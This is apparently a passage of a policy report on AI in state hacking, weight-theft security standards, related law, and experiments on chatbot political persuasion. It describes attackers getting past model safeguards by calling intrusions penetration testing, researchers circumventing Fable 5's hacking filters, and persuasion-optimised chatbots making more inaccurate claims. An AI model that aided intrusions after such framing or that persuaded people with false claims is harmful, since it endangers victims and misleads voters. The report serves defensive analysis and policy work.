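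Numbers for Vapor Panda, another Chinese group that used ARTEX, are just as hard to reconcile. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) cites the security firm CrowdStrike as saying that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) also cites CrowdStrike, but reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

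### Open-weight models in state hands

States also use models that no developer supervises. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which was meant to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta objected that its terms forbade military use.

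ChatBIT is a documented case of military researchers fine-tuning an open-weight model, but for intelligence work, not breaking into networks. A research paper is not proof that an army ever deployed the model.

Hackers have found a cheaper way than fine-tuning to give a model specialised knowledge. Google saw some of them experiment with a collection of more than 85,000 real software flaws, which a Chinese website had gathered between 2010 and 2016. The model reads relevant examples along with its task, and its weights do not change. GTG-10007 similarly gave its agents a growing store of notes on flaws. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning gpt-oss added little hacking skill.

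By 2026, state-linked hackers were routinely using open-weight models. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for scouting and malware development. The firm's chief analyst described DeepSeek as fairly powerful, with very weak safeguards against hacking. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the groups' orders.

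The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers were running and found that they most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributed this choice to the models' ability, low cost and lack of noticeable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. These hackers evidently did not think they needed the strongest model available.

ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli account of Google's September findings, describes a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, that broke into organisations' cloud accounts and installed open-weight models there. The victims paid for the computing, and no AI company could see the group's requests to the models.

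### What the reporters can and cannot see

An AI company can examine only its own accounts. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure does not measure the share of all hackers who use AI in this way, because the sample leaves out accounts that Anthropic's detection missed, and malware requests are among those it is most likely to catch. If every state hacker moved from Claude to a private copy of DeepSeek, Anthropic would find fewer such accounts even if the attacks continued.

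Even when the companies catch an operation, they often see only part of it. One China-linked group in Google's September report switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, so each developer saw only the part that used its own model. Chinese developers, whose models many attackers prefer, do not report misuse at all, according to Lee. American models may therefore look more important to hackers than they are.

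Investigators who start from the victim avoid this bias, because a break-in leaves traces whichever model the attackers used, but they often cannot identify the model. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream analysed the attack but could not identify the model. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but did not say who was responsible.

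Nearly everyone who reports on these attacks has something to gain. Anthropic wants restrictions on Chinese AI companies. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Google responded to its November findings with its own security system, as Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) notes. The FBI emphasized Chinese models two months after it joined other agencies in accusing Chinese AI companies of copying American ones. CNN reported that accusation alongside a threat of sanctions from the Treasury Secretary. These interests don't make the reports false, but they are a reason to give more weight to findings that several parties confirm, as with ConnectWise, where the victim and a rival security firm supported much of Microsoft's account.

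### New abilities or faster work

The companies mostly agree that AI has sped up familiar methods. Anthropic said that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers still used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. Google said the same of the intrusions in its November report. Their agreement is fairly good evidence, because both companies would attract more attention by claiming the opposite.

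Still, in 2026 Google reported two cases in which AI did more than save hackers time. In May it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, although the attacker needed a valid password first. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. In November it reported the first attackers whose AI system found and exploited flaws with no human involved, as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) recounts. The system compared web software before and after each security update, identified what the update had repaired, and attacked sites that had not installed it. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks.

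Criminals were responsible for the May exploit, and Google named no state behind the November system, whose operator left notes in Russian. State groups were experimenting with similar tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that current tools are detectable because they produce a lot of suspicious traffic, but that Google expects sophisticated autonomous attacks within three to six months.

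The main change in 2026 is therefore how much one person can do. Finding unknown flaws and running dozens of break-ins at once used to require a large, skilled team. The strongest states already had such teams, so AI mainly makes them faster and lets them attack less important targets, while weaker states and small groups gain abilities they previously could not pay for. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, similarly thinks well-resourced states keep an edge in long, sophisticated operations.

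No one has shown that state hackers stole a frontier model to do any of this. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards, so there is little evidence of what a state could do with such a model after removing its refusals. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to get access to an unreleased version of Claude. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

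## Safeguards against weight theft and misuse of stolen models

Once a state runs stolen weights on its own machines, neither refusals nor tamper-resistant training is likely to stop it from using the model for hacking. Safeguards therefore have to make the weights harder to steal or reduce the advantage a thief gains over everyone else.

### What SL5 would take

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has produced the most detailed plan for stopping the strongest states from stealing weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft as additions to the catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use. The June edition lists 43 controls in 10 families, covering only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants developers to be able to reach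 SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The network that holds the protected models has no connection to the internet. Inside it, "weight enclaves" contain the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies one building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must be made on encrypted disks. Researchers work outside the enclaves, in the wider protected network.

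The buildings follow the US rules for rooms where intelligence staff handle highly secret material. They have unbroken walls, shielding to contain the signals that equipment gives off, and no wireless devices. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, and only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, so bribing one employee is not enough.

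This design rules out serving customers over the internet. The draft is mainly meant for a company that earns more by using its best models for in-house AI research than by selling access to them. Today's developers sell access to most of their best models, so they could apply the full standard only to models they chose not to sell online.

Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. Companies often train a model across several sites, but the enclaves are not allowed to network with each other, so the sites might have to exchange their training progress on disks once a day. All incoming data needs screening for material that could corrupt a model, but no reliable method exists. They also do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager would certify the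 building, and they question how much assurance that gives.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

In 2024 RAND estimated that defences against the most capable states, which it calls security level 5 (SL5), might take about five years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that proven technologies are already enough to build a limited SL5 facility. It would run trained models on fixed software and would not train new ones.

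The design has three main elements.

- **Partitioning** divides the system into separate parts that hold only what they need. An attacker who breaks into the part that receives requests would not thereby reach the weights.
- **Data diodes** are links that physically carry data in one direction. An optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other is a simple example, and no software fault can reverse it. Answers still have to leave somehow, so a diode cannot stop a thief from hiding data in them. The outgoing link needs a cap or output checks as well.
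- **Formally verified protocols** are rules for exchanges between the parts that engineers have proved correct mathematically. A test covers the cases somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every case. Proofs are practical mainly for small, simple components, which is one reason why RAND wants the facility to have as few features as possible. They also don't protect against a mistake in the rule itself, or against a corrupt technician.

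RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends these centres for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so "can be built today" means that the parts exist, but no one has yet shown that the whole design works.

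### Keeping weights encrypted while chips use them

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by giving the chip a protected area that the rest of the server cannot read. Before the company sends the weights, the chip signs a report on its identity and software, and the company releases the decryption key only after checking that report. An attacker who has taken over the server's operating system would see encrypted data.

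Early versions of confidential computing on GPUs left large gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 encrypted data travelling between the main processor and the chip, but not the chip's own memory or the direct links between chips. The unencrypted links matter for frontier models, which have to be spread over many chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the next generation, Blackwell, as protecting the weights in all of these places. NVIDIA reports, based on its own measurements, that this slows the chips very little once they are running steadily.

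Confidential computing protects well against remote hackers but less well against attackers with physical access to the hardware, such as a technician recruited by a state. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that designers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks, so a developer still has to trust its cloud provider to guard the machines. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia does not promise that its Blackwell chip will resist such attacks. Part of the chip's isolation also depends on the main processor.

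*CloakLM* (2026) argues that it does little once an attacker can read the chip's memory directly. That describes the H100 better than Blackwell.

Researchers have proposed several ways to bind weights more tightly to hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares two of them with confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sealed device called a secure weight module.

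| Approach | How it protects the weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Weights are readable only inside a protected area | Limited resistance to physical attack |
| Chip fingerprint | The model runs correctly only on one particular chip, identified by tiny manufacturing differences | The company must match each copy to a chip |
| Secure weight module | A sealed device stores the weights, does all the calculation and gives out only answers | Probably several years from production |
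| Weights built into the chip | The weights are a permanent part of the circuit | The company cannot update the model |

The secure weight module looks the most useful against states because it has no operating system or general-purpose software to attack. It is also hard to make because it would need the power of a full AI chip, whereas the sealed devices that banks and governments use to store encryption keys do fairly simple calculations. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance able to withstand a state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and suggest that the module should slow a model by less than 10%. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation.

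### What developers have promised, and who has checked

Gekker and colleagues report that leading developers agree on the value of confidential computing. OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Anthropic published a design with the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and describes it as one component of protecting weights. None of the three developers says in these statements that the protection is in place. Gekker and colleagues describe OpenAI's work with Microsoft and Anthropic's work with Amazon as efforts to bring confidential computing into regular use.

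Anthropic has given more detail than most about its existing defences. In May 2025 it announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, so it was not promising to stop an OC5 operation. The company has since loosened its general commitments by dropping a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. This change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026.

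A 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, criticised the security plans of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, a level that would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The proposal found no concrete security measures in OpenAI's commitments for comparable models.

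Outsiders cannot readily test any of these statements. Gekker and colleagues found that regulators and auditors lack practical ways to check whether a company meets a security standard, and that no commercial testing service can fully imitate the most capable states. They suggest government-run test attacks and point to the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every operating reactor. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI companies and would profit from this advice. They disclose this, and reviewers with no such interest examined the paper. Their point about auditing is also hard to dispute, because RAND's levels describe what a company should achieve and were not written as an inspection manual.

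Official standards are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, analyses threats to these sites and makes basic recommendations. NIST also put the SL5 standard on the agenda of a July workshop. The older certificates that companies display were not written for sites that train frontier models, and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where they fall short.

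### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyber attack. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, explains what "adequate" means. Companies that sign must name the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also keep a register of the devices and places that hold the weights, and restrict and monitor access to them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

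The Code does not require SL4 or SL5. A company can satisfy it with defences against criminals and insiders, unless the company expects other attackers. The Code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights are free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

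The definition of an incident covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for espionage, the theft would probably not trigger a report, and the public is least likely to learn about this kind of theft in any other way. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

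In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule would have covered only transfers that companies chose to make, so it would have helped against theft mainly by keeping weights out of poorly protected data centres abroad.

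### The order to suspend Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

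Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of them. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, joined talks with the government before the U.S. order. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. In *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, Gold (2026) quotes the company's warning that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

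The full reason for the order is still uncertain. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government did not publish its letter, and that a security researcher who saw Amazon's work considered it defensive research. One report, based on a single source, linked the order to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to the model and might distil it. Anthropic says officials never raised this concern with the company.

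The government backed down within three weeks. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted companies and agencies, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence. By 1 July it had lifted all the controls. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the government had still not explained them.

Export law is hard to apply to AI services. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that American models and their weights stay in the United States while people everywhere use them through the internet. It is unclear whether the export is the weights, each answer or the model's ability itself. If answers count, the Commerce Department could control almost any AI service, and it would do so by private letter instead of a public rule that companies could comment on.

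The order did nothing directly to prevent weight theft, because a thief with the weights needs no account. It may have made theft more attractive, since a stolen copy is worth more when nobody can buy access. Blocking accounts hinders distillation, but only while the block lasts, and it also shuts out legitimate customers.

Releasing a model in stages is a more limited version of the same idea. Anthropic first gave Mythos to key partners so they could find and fix flaws in important software, and later released the safeguarded Fable 5 to the public. An executive order also asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced hacking skills up to 30 days before other partners receive them.

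The head start helps defenders, but delaying release by thirty days would also give a thief who stole the model early thirty more days' lead, so the weights need their strongest protection during testing. Staged release also depends on choosing the right partners. Users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too strict, and Hugging Face had already found during its own emergency that such filters can block people investigating an attack.

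### Sanctions over distillation

The American government has threatened to punish past copying with sanctions. The Treasury Secretary raised the possibility after the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies in September 2026, and a House committee had already advanced a bill to authorise them. Sanctions usually freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it.

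Sanctions could hurt a company like Alibaba, which trades around the world and has far more to lose than a small laboratory. But sanctions cannot take back a model after other people have downloaded its weights, and without a claim that Beijing ordered the copying, it is harder to present the companies as arms of the state. A government that wanted other countries to join the sanctions would also have to show them some of Anthropic's private records.

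Sanctions are even less suited to weight theft. An intelligence service that keeps a stolen model for its own hackers has no product to boycott and no foreign customers to lose. The threat of sanctions works best against companies that want to sell products, and those companies have mostly found distillation sufficient.

### Whether the protection is worth its price

IFP estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gave no breakdown. It argues that companies will not pay for this themselves, because a theft would harm the country more than the company, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. This is a good argument for public money or for rules that bind every developer equally, but it doesn't show that tens of billions is a sensible amount. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add secure buildings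 and chips at short notice, so waiting until the need is clear would not work.

The objection that SL5 would slow research is harder to answer. Researchers could no longer freely try code directly on the weights, and training across several sites might become impractical. Supporters of SL5 reply that preparing the option slows nobody down, since companies would switch it on only when they needed it. The timing weakens this reply, because the task force allows six months for switching on, about as long as a leading model keeps its advantage in hacking over open-weight models. A company that waited until a dangerous model existed would finish protecting it around the time an equally capable one became free to download. To have the protection in place in time, it would have to decide one model earlier.

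A company also has to guard against risks from the people and suppliers it depends on. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China makes most of the generators, transformers and other critical components for data centres and could delay deliveries. Delays threaten construction more than the weights, but outside equipment can also carry hidden flaws. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes that the Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage companies from buying the components in China. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that one bad supplier cannot defeat the encryption alone. Developers have far fewer manufacturers to choose from for AI chips, and have to persuade them to add protections years in advance.

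Vetting and monitoring staff raises similar difficulties. Thiergart and colleagues offer no settled way to vet people who are not American citizens, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its employees. The government's Mythos order used nationality as a shortcut and locked out Anthropic's own foreign staff along with everybody else. Vetting each person according to what they can access is slower but lets a company keep the people it needs.

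The most serious objection to spending billions on guarding a model is that an open-weight equal will be public within months. Hackers linked to the Chinese state already use open-weight models for real attacks, and the planned American scheme for testing new models exempts open-weight ones. The spending would be pointless if the facility protected only one model, but a secure data centre can hold each new model in turn, so it will keep protecting weights worth stealing as long as the developer stays ahead. The objection is stronger against protecting every model at that level. The European Code already drops its security duties for models that open ones have overtaken, and a developer could similarly keep SL5 for its newest models and move older ones to cheaper protection.

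## Experiments on how far AI can change political opinions

An AI-written message affects an election only if it changes what voters think or do. Researchers have tested the effect on opinions by surveying people before and after they talk to a chatbot. In these experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes changed opinions more than campaign advertisements usually do, and more than skilled human persuaders did. Most of the change disappeared within months, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a real campaign.

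### How the experiments work

In most of the studies, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, for example that the minimum wage should rise. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, or to a control group, which does not. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. In some studies, the researchers contact participants again weeks or months later.

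The persuasion effect is the average difference between the groups at the end. Suppose both groups start at 45, the control group ends at 46 and the treatment group at 56. The effect is 10 points, because opinions would have risen by one point anyway, as they did in the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else. A 10-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

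Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chat with the same kind of bot about travel. Half of the twelve topics concern AI chatbots themselves, so even the control conversation could change people's views on those. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compares chatbots with 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates. Its chatbot conversations could run for up to 500 seconds, which gave the bots much more time with each person.

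### How far opinions move

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, ranging from a model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The preprint lists 76,977 participants, but a summary of the published paper lists 42,357, because many people took part more than once.

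The average effect was 9.4 points. The strongest unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, reached 11.8. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the AI model, its instructions and its training. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the position.

Opinions about candidates in a national election are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each to a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers told the bots to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the other person's views.

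AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while a pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. According to Polskie Radio, these effects were about four times as large as those of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies that an advertisement moved voters by around one point or less.

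Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections with about 1,500 and 2,100 people respectively, according to Scientific American. The bots moved opposition supporters there by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior researcher on both papers, told AFP that about one person in ten in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). A likely reason for the gap is that Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade and had little left to learn about him.

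### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Campaigns can already hire people to persuade voters, so a chatbot's uplift depends on how it compares with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several frontier models with five kinds of human persuader. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The study was released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and a follow-up survey was added later.

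| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the topics a week ahead; about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 |
| 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the topics; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
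| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 |

After allowing for chance, none of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more facts, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

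The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before replying, as the debaters did. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

This result suggests that the human experts lost largely because they had to type. The debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, and could not paste in prepared text. People speak several times faster. A canvasser on a doorstep can also smile, listen and be a neighbour, which the experiment did not allow. The study shows that AI beats experts in text chat, which campaigns do use, but it did not test who would win face to face.

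In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. However, donating a few pence of a bonus is a much smaller step than changing a vote.

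### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a combination of model, persuasion training, instructions and personal tailoring, then estimated how much each contributed to persuasion.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |
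| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive reply, with open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same, with closed models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The second model in this table is a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the opinion change produced by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The Llama model is small enough to run on a good laptop, so a group without much money or computing power could build a strong persuader from an open-weight model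 if it had conversation data on this scale, which is probably harder to get than the model.

The estimate of how model size affects persuasion comes from comparing models across a wide range of sizes. It is reliable for the open-weight models, which the researchers had all trained to converse in the same way. Among commercial models, the developer's final training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

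Personal tailoring did much less than many people have feared, never adding more than one point even when the model knew a person's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. An earlier experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, suggested that tailoring matters more. It had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person. When one side was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time if the model had personal details about its opponent. Without those details, GPT-4 did no better than a human. The larger experiments deserve more weight because they tested three methods of tailoring on far more people. Still, any conversation allows some tailoring, since people usually say what they think and the model responds to it.

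The most effective instruction told the model to provide many facts. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length, were all less effective, and two of them did worse than no strategy. Across the eight instructions tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The 2026 study found the same pattern among humans and machines. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, being an AI no longer gave a clear advantage.

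Researchers do not know why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. No one varied the number of claims by itself, either. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and made participants wait, and participants felt less understood as well as less informed. The idea that the number of claims drives persuasion is plausible and fits two large studies, but the evidence for it is still mainly correlational.

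In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they had reason to think it was politically biased.

### Why the persuasive settings were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations in their experiments. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Accuracy mostly fell where persuasion rose. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts to argue, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model also lowered accuracy, but only by about two percentage points.

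The most persuasive conversations contained about seven times as many false claims as the average conversation, although the share of claims that were inaccurate was less than twice as high. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims.

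The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that a model which has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. This explanation fits the results, since a debater asked for thirty arguments has to use weaker ones than a debater asked for three.

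A campaign could in principle avoid the trade-off by checking the bot's claims before sending them. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made the open-weight models about five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. But a dishonest campaign has no strong reason to check claims, because listeners rarely notice false ones. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

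The errors may also favour one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the bots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every bot to be truthful. In a commentary quoted in Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven and that they pass this imbalance on to voters.

All these accuracy figures depend on the automatic checker. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings agreed closely with the checker's (a correlation of 0.84). But the sample came only from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the checker handles the newer models, whose accuracy looked worst.

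### Messages and articles that do not answer back

AI-written text can also persuade as a one-way message, the form most political content takes. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people. Participants who read a message written by a language model changed their views more than a control group on issues such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. The messages were about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people.

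*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns with articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote to make the same points. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Even this old model was nearly as persuasive as the human propagandists, so its main benefit to them is cheaper writing.

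In the 2025 experiments, conversations with AI models moved political opinions about 50% more than 200-word messages written by the same models. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, according to the accepted manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The conversations took longer than reading a message, so some of the gain may come from the extra time and information.

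In contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that their experiments were much larger. A small study can easily miss a difference of three points, so the two results are compatible if the benefit of conversation is real but moderate.

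### Whether deepfakes deceive more than other falsehoods

A deepfake, unlike an argument, gives people false evidence that something happened. Researchers therefore ask whether viewers believe the event took place, and whether a headline alone would have convinced them.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, first circulated in 2021, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,750 Americans a news feed that might include a false scandal about a senator as a deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed the scandal, but the text and audio convinced about as many. Hameleers (2024) compared deepfakes with ordinary video that had been misleadingly edited or presented, and did not find the deepfakes more convincing.

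Video may make people a little surer than text does that an event took place, without changing their opinions much more. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans political messages either as video or as a transcript. Viewers were somewhat more likely than readers to believe that the person had really said the words, but the video was only slightly more persuasive.

Deepfakes can also do harm by making people unsure. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 British people a fake video of Barack Obama. Few believed he had said the words, but the versions that did not reveal that the video was fake left more people uncertain, and uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

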